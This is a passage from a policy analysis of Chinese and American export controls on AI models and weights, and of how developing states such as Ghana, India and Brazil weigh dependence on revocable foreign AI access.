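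The third test can cover smaller models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and which Rong places in the top ten. A model can drop out of the top ten as better ones appear, so this test might restrict a model when it is new but no longer apply a few months later. The size threshold does not adjust this way, although the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026).

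A model of any size can also be covered because of its training data. *What Is the 'Chinese AI Ban' About?*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". These are legal categories for information that bears on national security or the public interest. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so a foreign customer would find it hard to predict whether the next model will need a licence.

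The proposed licences are not yet in force, but a duty to register exports has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a sale better than a public download, which has no single recipient and no price. Even so, the government learns from registration what is about to leave the country while it can still intervene.

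### Why an API is easier to get than weights

The draft treats the same restricted model very differently depending on how a foreign customer would use it. *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, sets out the ministry's distinctions.

| Form of access to a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | No export licence |
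| Lightweight version on a user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights already published | No export licence |
| New publication of weights | Licence, normally automatic |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Unpublished weights on a foreign customer's machines | Licence, after review |

The draft would make a new Chinese model easier to get through an API than as weights, although recipient states usually consider the API risky and weights safe. The ministry reasons that an API customer receives a service while the technology stays in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly about remote software in 2009 and 2014, before the June order treated API use as an export.

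The draft would be hardest on a ministry that wants a Chinese company to install a closed model in a data centre in its own country. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, has more than 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu has not published its weights. A Chinese vendor would need an export licence to install it in Accra, and might need another for each major update. The same ministry could use ERNIE through an API without a Chinese export licence.

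The API is still revocable, since Baidu could close the account or Beijing could change the rule. The draft changes when a state is exposed to the risk. An API customer can lose the service on any day, whereas a state that wants weights can be refused them only before it downloads them. A ministry could therefore reasonably use a Chinese API for new models while downloading every useful set of weights as soon as it is released.

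The draft also offers better terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. They would get "more convenience and support" for exports needed for capacity building and technology sharing. This resembles the American offer to double a country's chip cap in return for assurances.

### Kimi K3 and its successors

The draft appears not to cover Kimi K3's weights, which Moonshot published in July. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, and Rong applies this exclusion to K3. The Chinese debate uses "open source" loosely for models that anyone can download. A stricter reading might leave K3 outside the exclusion, because its licence requires larger resellers to seek Moonshot's agreement, but it would not bring back the copies already abroad.

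The law is less certain for companies that need Moonshot's agreement. A state telephone company in Ghana that wanted to sell K3 to banks might need a license from Moonshot, and licensing a listed technology for use abroad requires registration. Moonshot could argue that the exclusion still applies because the weights are public. That argument would be much weaker if the telephone company wanted a version that Moonshot had adapted privately.

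A successor with as many parameters as K3 would be a restricted technology until Moonshot published it. But Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) notes that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. The ministry's phrase for this roughly means that a company can export as soon as it has filed. If officials apply the rule as described, Moonshot would have to file some paperwork, and the licence would make little difference to a foreign ministry.

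A government can slow a licensing system without changing its rules. In April 2025, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and of magnets containing them. The requirement came during a tariff dispute with the United States but applied to every country. By early June, European car-parts makers reported that officials had granted only about a quarter of their applications and that some factories had stopped production lines. China has promised faster treatment for open models than it ever did for magnets, but it could withdraw that treatment much more quickly than it could create a new licensing system.

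The promise of automatic licences also covers only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. It is unclear when a general-purpose model that can do these things would count as such technology. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went public around the time of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The model can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. On a broad reading of the prohibition, Beijing could block the export of a more capable successor. This should worry a state that uses open weights to defend its networks more than one that uses them to run a pension helpline.

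### Releases since October

The first weeks were reassuring. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing for overseas use. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market. The report still indicates that the authorities expect developers to register open releases as well as private sales, and that two developers completed the process in less than a week.

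Two quick registrations by well-known companies, announced through a state-affiliated account, are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they disliked. Moonshot provided better evidence when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. So while Beijing was still consulting on the rules, it allowed the release of a model that Raschka placed only 64 days behind the closed ones.

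The two ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after comments closed. That delay is normal. China took almost a year to finalise the draft revision it issued in December 2022, and just over six months to finalise the one from January 2025. At that pace, the new rules would arrive between spring and autumn 2027. Until then, developers would have to register. The rules may also change. Yuyuan Tantian quotes lawyers who took part in the preparations and saw some technical limits change as the industry advanced. The lawyers now want clearer guidance on how to apply the rules.

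### Will China keep publishing?

Chinese developers publish their models partly to make money. BOFIT explains that they hope to gain market share and then sell cloud and support services to companies that build on their models. Wide use also helps developers improve the models, which leads to more use, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By March 2026, Hugging Face users had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

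Open weights also benefit the Chinese state. Cheung and Wang think they help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers common models to optimise for. Open weights also help China diplomatically, because every American restriction makes a free Chinese model look more dependable. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

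Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line. Xi's next point in the speech was that AI must be kept secure and controllable, and Chinese policy has long emphasized both development and security without ranking them. Anyone can use open weights for attacks, including on China. Publishing them also lets American competitors study a model's design, which is in tension with Beijing's wish to keep advanced technology from the West.

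The balance between these reasons could shift as Chinese models improve. A company that trails its competitors gains a lot by giving its model away, because few foreigners would pay much for the second best. If it catches up, it can charge for access, so it gives up more revenue by publishing. The danger from misuse also grows with capability. Both changes would encourage Beijing and Chinese developers to hold back their best models while still publishing good ones. K3's terms for resellers may be an early step in this direction.

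The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing open-weight releases while making clear that it could stop them. The evidence so far supports this view. A recipient state can reasonably expect more Chinese open weights in 2027, but it would be unwise to sign a ten-year plan that depends on getting each year's best model.

### What could Washington stop?

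In July 2026, Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open models, and the Commerce Department reportedly halted work on a draft. The United States cannot order Moonshot to keep its weights private, so it would have to act through companies and customers it can reach.

The department can ban transactions in the United States involving technology from countries it considers adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. A similar ban on Chinese models might force Hugging Face to remove them and American cloud companies to stop offering them. A ministry in Accra could still download the weights from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope and run them on its own machines. A ministry that rents from an American cloud would have more trouble, even though the model is Chinese and its weights are open.

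Washington has also restricted exports to Chinese developers, including Zhipu, which it put on its list of restricted companies in January 2025. The listing limits what Americans can supply to Zhipu but not what Zhipu can publish, and the company later released the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Limiting the computing power that Chinese developers need to train their next models would probably be more effective. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes it harder for them to rent American chips abroad. If the rule works as intended, China's open models will improve more slowly, and a ministry in Accra will still be able to download a free model, but a weaker one than it otherwise would. Stricter measures against distillation could have the same effect.

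American developers are easier to control. If the Commerce Department narrowed its exemption for published technology, developers could challenge the change on constitutional grounds, because American courts treated source code as speech in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Nobody knows whether courts would extend this to model weights, which are trillions of numbers that no human can read. Companies have also lobbied against restrictions, as NVIDIA did in its letter, and their commercial interest may protect recipient states better than the constitutional argument.

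Companies can also stop publishing open weights without being ordered to. For now, Amazon publishes Ergo, NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models and Google publishes its Gemma models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Amazon and NVIDIA earn money from the computing that open models need. Google and OpenAI sell access to stronger closed models, so they have good reason to keep their open models weaker. Meta, once the main American advocate of open weights, became more hesitant in July 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

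New open weights would become scarce only if Chinese and American developers both stopped releasing them, and even then some would come from companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. A complete stop is therefore less likely than a halt in either country, but one event could lead both countries to halt. If criminals used an open model to shut down hospitals or a power grid, the Chinese and American governments would both have reason to restrict the next release. Recipient states would then have to rely on the copies they had already made.

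## What have recipient states said and done?

In their joint public statements, developing states mostly ask for money, computing power and skills. Some also ask for open models, usually so that they can adapt them to local needs. Their national AI projects rely heavily on American chips and American open weights, and most of these projects began before the June 2026 cut-off. India is the clearest case of a government reported to have changed its plans because of the cut-off.

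### New Delhi, before the cut-off

At the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. According to the official text of his speech, PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he argued that AI would benefit the world only if it was shared, and that open code lets more people make it safer. He listed national sovereignty among India's principles for AI, but explained it as people owning the data they generate. When he told the audience to "keep the command in our own hands", he meant that people should control machines, as a driver decides whether to follow a satnav. He did not discuss the possibility of a supplier withdrawing its service.

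Ninety countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, have endorsed the summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Malaysia and Nigeria are not on the list. The declaration says affordable access to AI is important and recommends open-source applications "where appropriate". It does not call on suppliers to give notice before they end a service or to keep one running during a dispute, and the schemes it mentions are voluntary. The United States and China both endorsed it, so a clause to restrain them from cutting off access would have needed their agreement.

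Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more confrontational. Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* quotes his complaint that "a handful of conglomerates" were taking data from Brazil's citizens and public bodies without returning equivalent value. He presented agreements with India as a way to avoid a new Cold War between two powers. Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026) reports that his ministers used the summit to promote digital sovereignty and a 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) national AI plan for 2024 to 2028. Lula was clearly worried about dependence, but in these remarks he objected to who profits from AI and who controls it, and those problems would exist even if no supplier ever cut off access.

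### The UN dialogue, after the cut-off

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, negotiates jointly at the United Nations and usually issues statements with China. In May 2026, five weeks before the cut-off, the Group of 77 (2026) told a preparatory meeting for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that "measures that restrict technology flows" could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. It asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to computing, data and foundational models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

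This is the closest the Group came to addressing revocable access, but the sentence against restrictions may be standard wording carried over from its decades of opposition to economic sanctions. A demand for non-discriminatory access would also not have helped in June, because the US order treated all foreigners alike.

The dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after Anthropic restored Fable 5. In its statement there, the Group of 77 mentioned neither the cut-off nor open models. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four areas of work: permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary financing, practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It also warned that countries will increasingly be divided by their capacity to shape the technology, including their ability to adapt it to national conditions. Open weights would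 help countries adapt it, but the Group did not make that connection.

The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries' governments, asked for open-source AI, saying that it makes localised applications possible. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists open-source AI fifth among its priorities, after control of national data, a global fund, training partnerships and mandatory technology transfer. The co-chairs' summary of the dialogue, which drew delegations from 163 countries, also records calls for more computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

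The Group's silence about June is weak evidence that its members were unconcerned. More than 130 governments have to agree on each statement, which tends to remove anything recent or contentious, and some of them would not want to criticise Washington while negotiating over trade or aid. Members could also raise the matter individually. The July statement does show which requests all of them could support, mainly ones about paying for AI and learning to use it.

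### Joining China's organisation

Later in July, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan. Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity, and China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional bodies such as the African Union. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended the accompanying conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

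Membership does not mean that these states have chosen China as their supplier. Brazil and Indonesia had endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside the United States five months earlier. Brazil joined even though Lula, after mentioning China's plan for the organisation in February, had added that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", as ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports. A founding member gets training and, under China's draft export rules, easier terms for some technology, and it can still buy American chips.

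China's statements are a poor guide to what its partners want, because China is a supplier state. For example, its ambassador spoke in favor of digital sovereignty in Geneva, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

### India's reaction, and Europe's

Three days after the June order, Indian newspapers reported that the government was planning AI infrastructure under domestic control to limit the damage from any future restrictions, and had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, attributes this to The Economic Times, which relied on an unnamed source, so the report is credible but not an official position. The plan would extend India's existing work. The government launched its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with over $1 billion, and by June 2026 the programme had more than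 38,000 AI chips, about twice as many as in January 2025.

Indians outside the government said much more. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said there was "no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to embrace open-source models. Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026) reports that the head of Sarvam, an Indian developer, warned against mistaking access for ownership. He was probably right, though he has a commercial interest because Sarvam sells a domestic alternative.

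Other business leaders disagreed. Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, and N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata group, want India to concentrate on applications, according to Outlook Business's *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. India would then need access to good models but would not have to train the best ones itself. That makes sense if a company can switch from one foreign model to another when it has to.

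European reactions were more vocal. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council called the event a wake-up call and proposed greater European autonomy. President Emmanuel Macron said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI, according to Kapoor (2026) in *National Security vs AI Access*.

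France is unusual in having its own developer, Mistral, which can gain customers when governments turn away from American models. A Ghanaian ministry may share the French fear of losing access, but it has no national supplier.

### What does the Sovereign AI Index count?

The most complete record of what governments have done is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists government-backed projects to build up domestic AI in countries other than the United States and China. To be included, a project must have a documented government commitment, an explicit national purpose and real public resources. Where the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

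CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Four in ten of those countries had only one project. Ten countries joined the index in the first half of the year, all of them low- or middle-income, including Ghana, Egypt, Nepal, Pakistan and Paraguay. Infrastructure such as data centres made up 80 per cent of the new projects.

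The projects counted differ enormously in size. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud counts as one project, as does a $4.2 million computing centre being built at the University of Cape Town with money from British and Canadian public bodies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's main page, reports that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the investment governments have disclosed, some of which has only been announced.

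These "sovereign" projects are rarely independent of foreign companies. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all projects have a known American partner. NVIDIA supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a data centre to avoid American cloud providers only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

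The index's data stop in June, so it contains almost nothing that a government could have planned in response to that month's cut-off. It also excludes contracts for ready-made AI services, including APIs, which are the kind of reliance a cut-off would expose. For example, it leaves out a programme with Anthropic that Rwanda's government announced in November 2025 to bring Chidi, a learning assistant that runs on Claude, to teachers and students. A country with three projects in the index could therefore also run most of its public services on a foreign API.

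### Which models do governments build on?

Few governments train a large model from scratch. Most take an open-weight model and train it further on local text, which costs far less. CNAS tracks about 63 model projects, 25 of which name their base model. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of those, followed by models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American.

Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen. By contrast, the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, reportedly from a base model that 01.AI keeps private. Kazakhstan may therefore need 01.AI's help to build a successor.

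The ranking is uncertain because 38 of the projects name no base model. CNAS says 21 projects trained a model from scratch, so at least 17 use an undisclosed base, more than the 14 that name Llama. If many of those 17 use Qwen, the American lead is much smaller. A government that depends on Washington for chips has some reason not to disclose that it uses a Chinese model.

Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for South-east Asian languages, shows how easily a government can switch base models. AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023. It later adapted Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, without having to give up the earlier ones. Sharma regards the mix of American and Chinese bases in the region's leading models as a deliberate hedge, but warns that it will last only while switching stays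 cheap.

In September 2025, Nigeria's government released N-ATLaS, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Uganda's Sunbird AI used Alibaba's Qwen to build models that cover 31 Ugandan languages. Schoemaker cites Sunbird's work as part of an African response to external control, though Sunbird still depends on Alibaba or another foreign developer for its next base model.

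Malaysia found that having open weights did not solve the problem of hardware. In 2025 it launched what it called sovereign AI, using DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. Sharma recounts that the government retracted the announcement within a day, amid American pressure. Washington could not take DeepSeek's weights away from Malaysia, but it could make the arrangement diplomatically difficult. The episode also gives other governments a reason to say little in public about which model they choose.

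### The Gulf states accept conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted strict American conditions in return for the best chips. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025, the Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they build at home. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

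These governments knew that the United States could refuse the next shipment. They still judged the access worthwhile, and the United States gave the Emirates better terms in July 2026. They also kept alternatives. K2 Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi released with G42 in September 2025, is built on Qwen, and another Emirati institute has trained its own Falcon models since 2023.

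Few developing states could copy this. The Gulf states could offer large investments in America and cheap energy for data centres, and American companies wanted their business enough to lobby for them. Ghana could accept the same security conditions but would have far less influence if the US government later reversed its decision.

### Why downloads do not measure reliance

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of newly adapted models on the site started from a Chinese base. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, as reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Chatham House cites a count of nearly a billion downloads for Qwen alone.

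Visits to chatbot websites show the opposite pattern. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6 per cent. The two measures can differ because the people who download models are developers, while website visitors are members of the public.

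Neither figure is strong evidence of how much governments use these models. A ministry that downloads Qwen once and uses it to answer a million pension questions adds one download, while a programmer whose test system fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year. Hugging Face's totals do not separate ministries from students, or models in daily use from models that someone tried and deleted. Counts of website visits exclude the ministry's use whether it runs its own copy or uses an API.

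CNAS found that about 60 per cent of base models in government projects are American, while 63 per cent of new adaptations on Hugging Face were Chinese. CNAS's count is closer to what governments do. Timing may explain much of the difference, because the CNAS index includes projects from as early as 2023, when Llama was the obvious choice and Chinese models were largely absent. If so, the Chinese share of government projects will rise as ministries replace old versions.

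### Why do governments choose open models?

A government may choose an open model because of price, language, control of its data or fear of a cut-off. These motives overlap, but each would lead it to buy something different.

| Main motive | What the government would probably choose |
|---|---|
| Price | The cheapest adequate service, often a foreign API |
| Language | Whichever base handles local languages best, adapted with local text |
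| Control of data | Machines inside the country, even if a foreign company runs them |
| Fear of a cut-off | Its own copy on its own machines, with spare parts and a tested substitute |

Governments adapt open models because it is cheaper than training their own from scratch, but price does not explain why they would run the models themselves. On the earlier estimates, a helpline giving 20,000 answers a day would cost about six times as much on the ministry's own machines as through Kimi K3's API. Sharma writes that developing countries can hardly be blamed if they "always pick the cheapest one", and that countries like Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control". She does not name the speakers, so the phrases are better evidence of how people discuss the choice than of any government's policy.

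Language is the reason for choosing open weights that is best supported by what governments have built. The Singaporean, Nigerian and Ugandan models were all made to serve languages that leading developers have neglected, and all came out before June 2026. Their makers would have wanted open weights even if American companies had guaranteed permanent access, because they needed to change the model itself.

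Data control explains some of the largest purchases. Abu Dhabi's government cloud uses more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips and runs on systems from the American company Oracle. A consultant on the project said it was meant partly to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. The arrangement serves that purpose well, but Oracle could still withdraw, so fear of a cut-off cannot have been the deciding concern. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models, although Apertus is well behind the best models overall.

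Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model and gives yet another reason for openness, the ability to inspect the system. In a publication by the Tony Blair Institute, the Ukrainian government explains that when a state uses AI in defence or health care, "you need to see inside it". This is the reason it states even though Ukraine is at war and depends on American support, which gives it unusually good reasons to think about American reliability.

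The best evidence that states fear a cut-off is CNAS's statement that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing foreign providers. South Korea's A.X K1, whose development SK Telecom led under a government programme, fits this description. The model's technical report lists reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models as an aim. But training from scratch is an odd precaution against losing access to a model, since a state can download an open-weight one and keep it. Training does protect a state if foreign developers stop publishing new models. It also builds engineers' skills and supports local companies, which governments want anyway.

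The trend is also uncertain. CNAS said in August that models trained from scratch make up about 40 per cent of model projects, a new high, but 21 out of about 63 is only a third. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, had already counted 21 such projects, including four that also used an existing base, among 50 in the index's April edition. If the two editions count the same way, the number did not grow and the share fell.

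Brazil's conduct after June is equally hard to interpret. In August, Lula announced a new supercomputer, a "Brazilian Cloud" and work on open-architecture chips, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). These projects would reduce several kinds of dependence. Their timing suggests they could be a reaction to the cut-off, but they also fit the national plan Brazil had adopted two years earlier.

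A government that feared a cut-off might respond without building anything. It could ask for a longer notice period in its next API contract, or pay a second supplier and test the switch. These steps are cheap and would be the clearest sign that the events of June had changed its behaviour, but such contracts are rarely public. Nobody seems to have listed the API and cloud agreements that developing states have signed, renewed or dropped since then.

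### Do cost and electricity matter more?

Most developing states arguably have more urgent problems than revocability. A foreign supplier cannot cut off a helpline that a ministry could not afford to start. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity. Schoemaker cites a UN estimate that about 15 per cent of the African market uses cloud services, compared with 71 per cent in Europe.

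Even a working service may lose more time to power cuts than to US controls. If the grid is up 95 per cent of the time and the ministry has no generator, its machines are down for about 18 days a year, about as long as the June controls lasted. This comparison understates the harm of the controls a little, because a ministry can buy a generator but no purchase would have restored Fable 5, and because a longer cut-off would do more harm than many short outages that staff have learned to work around. Still, a minister with money for either a generator or a second AI supplier would often be right to buy the generator.

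The Group of 77's requests fit this order of priorities, as does the large share of new projects that go to infrastructure. Zenobia Chan's commentary in The Straits Times, *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), fits it too. She begins with price, then adds political availability, local languages and the difficulty of changing suppliers. Her concern about political availability is that countries which are neither adversaries nor priority markets may get new models late or with features missing. She expects governments in the region to combine American and Chinese technology for different tasks.

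Schoemaker disagrees with this ranking and calls revocability arguably the most destabilising part of the problem, because a user can pay for access, train staff, put the model into a live service and still lose it. He is right about users who have reached that stage. Concern about a cut-off probably grows with use, which would explain why the strongest language about sovereignty comes from India and Brazil, where companies and public bodies already have a lot to lose. If so, poorer states will worry more about a cut-off as AI becomes affordable.

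This ranking is inferred from speeches and budgets, and both have biases. Diplomats asking for a global fund will stress what money can buy, and a government may stay silent about American reliability because it is negotiating with Washington. Public budgets show new data centres but seldom show whether a government has a fallback or is owed notice before a cut-off. Interviews with the officials who buy AI for ministries in Accra, Nairobi or Jakarta would be much better evidence, especially if they revealed what those officials had paid, or refused to pay, for such protection.

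## How does the risk of a cut-off change what a state will accept?

A supplier can promise access sincerely and later find that it would gain by breaking the promise. If the recipient foresees this, it may refuse a deal that would have suited both sides. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used it to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of them would have an incentive to renege, and no higher authority can enforce the agreement. An access bargain has the same weakness. If Washington stopped honouring one, Ghana could complain, but no court could restore its access to Anthropic's models.

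### Why a sincere promise may not last

The problem can arise without bad faith. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a government that wants only the best for its citizens will often depart from its own plans. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for their Nobel prize, gives the example of patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent. Once the invention exists, the monopoly mostly keeps the price high, so the government is tempted to end the monopoly early. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

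A ministry that builds its pension helpline on a foreign API is in the inventor's position. The supplier has to offer attractive terms until the ministry commits. By then the ministry has trained its staff and tested its prompts on one model, and citizens have come to rely on the answers. If the supplier state then makes the kind of unrelated demand that Dennis and colleagues feared, perhaps for a mining concession, the ministry will find it hard to refuse. Kydland and Prescott's government at least shared its citizens' aims, whereas a supplier state has its own, and the officials who made the promise may have left office before it has to be kept.

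### Control of the hub

Some states are unusually well placed to exploit this kind of dependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, point out that global networks tend to develop hubs. For example, SWIFT, the messaging system near Brussels that banks use to arrange international payments, served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). A state with legal authority over an AI provider can do both through an API, but not through weights that a ministry runs on its own machines.

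A state also needs laws and agencies that let it use its position. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could obtain data from its internet companies but had no institutions that could make them cut off foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department found that a letter under export control law was enough to require a cut-off.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply this theory to AI, note that the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. Such a hub is easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry gains little from other ministries using the same model, so it can switch without waiting for them. Farrell and Newman cite international oil as a market with too many sellers for any one state to control. AI for ordinary text work is closer to oil, while the few models that are best at finding software flaws are closer to SWIFT.

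Even a small alternative source of supply can greatly reduce a dominant power's influence. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) calculate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that this influence rises steeply as the power approaches control of an entire supply. A country under pressure is much better off if its adversary controls 85 per cent of an input rather than 95, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere may be enough to get by. Their estimates cover finance and manufacturing, not AI. If AI is similar, a few usable open models could considerably reduce a supplier state's influence, even if most governments never ran one.

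### Why Europe built Galileo

Satellite navigation is the usual example of allies refusing to depend on a service that one state controls. The US military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

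Europe's case for Galileo went beyond the risk of a cut-off. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999), which proposed the system, began with the danger of leaving safety-critical navigation outside European control. The Commission also warned that a monopoly supplier might later charge for GPS, which was free. It wanted European firms to share in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005, and it complained of poor GPS coverage in cities and the far north. It had considered sharing a system with the United States if Europe got firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in control, but the United States was unwilling to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. The Commission estimated that a separate system would cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion.

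The United States stopped degrading the GPS signal in May 2000, but Europe continued with Galileo. Later that year the Commission proposed to continue the project, and *Galileo project set to continue*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, repeated the complaint that GPS guaranteed neither accuracy nor continuity. In March 2002, when the project was in doubt, the Commission warned transport ministers about both the American monopoly and the loss to Europe's high-tech industries, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). The Commission was trying to win a vote, so it had reason to use every argument available. Fear of being cut off from GPS was clearly one motive, but nobody can say whether Europe would have paid for Galileo without the prospect of jobs.

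Galileo is better evidence of how states respond once they fear a cut-off. Europe kept relying on GPS for almost 18 years before Galileo began its initial services in December 2016, and the European Commission insisted that the two systems be compatible so that each could back up the other. Most developing states built no system of their own, but an ordinary phone in Accra can now use several because rival powers paid for them. Open weights could protect poorer states in a similar way.

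Comparing AI access to GPS understates the risk of a cut-off in one respect, because an API provider can close one ministry's account without affecting other customers. GPS receivers only pick up a broadcast signal, so the United States could hardly deny it to Ghana without also affecting neighbouring countries.

### When is a revocable service worth using?

The numbers in the following model are invented. Its purpose is to show what a state's decision depends on.

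A ministry can use a foreign service worth *s* a year or its own fallback worth *w* a year, both after running costs. Each year there is a chance *h* that the supplier cuts off the service. If that happens, the ministry has to switch to the fallback in a hurry and takes a one-time loss *L* from emergency contracts, retraining and wrong answers to citizens.

If the service lasts the year, the ministry is better off by *s* − *w* than it would have been with the fallback. If the supplier cuts it off, the ministry is worse off by *L*. The service is therefore the better choice on average when:

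(1 − *h*) × (*s* − *w*) > *h* × *L*

or, rearranged:

*h* / (1 − *h*) < (*s* − *w*) / *L*

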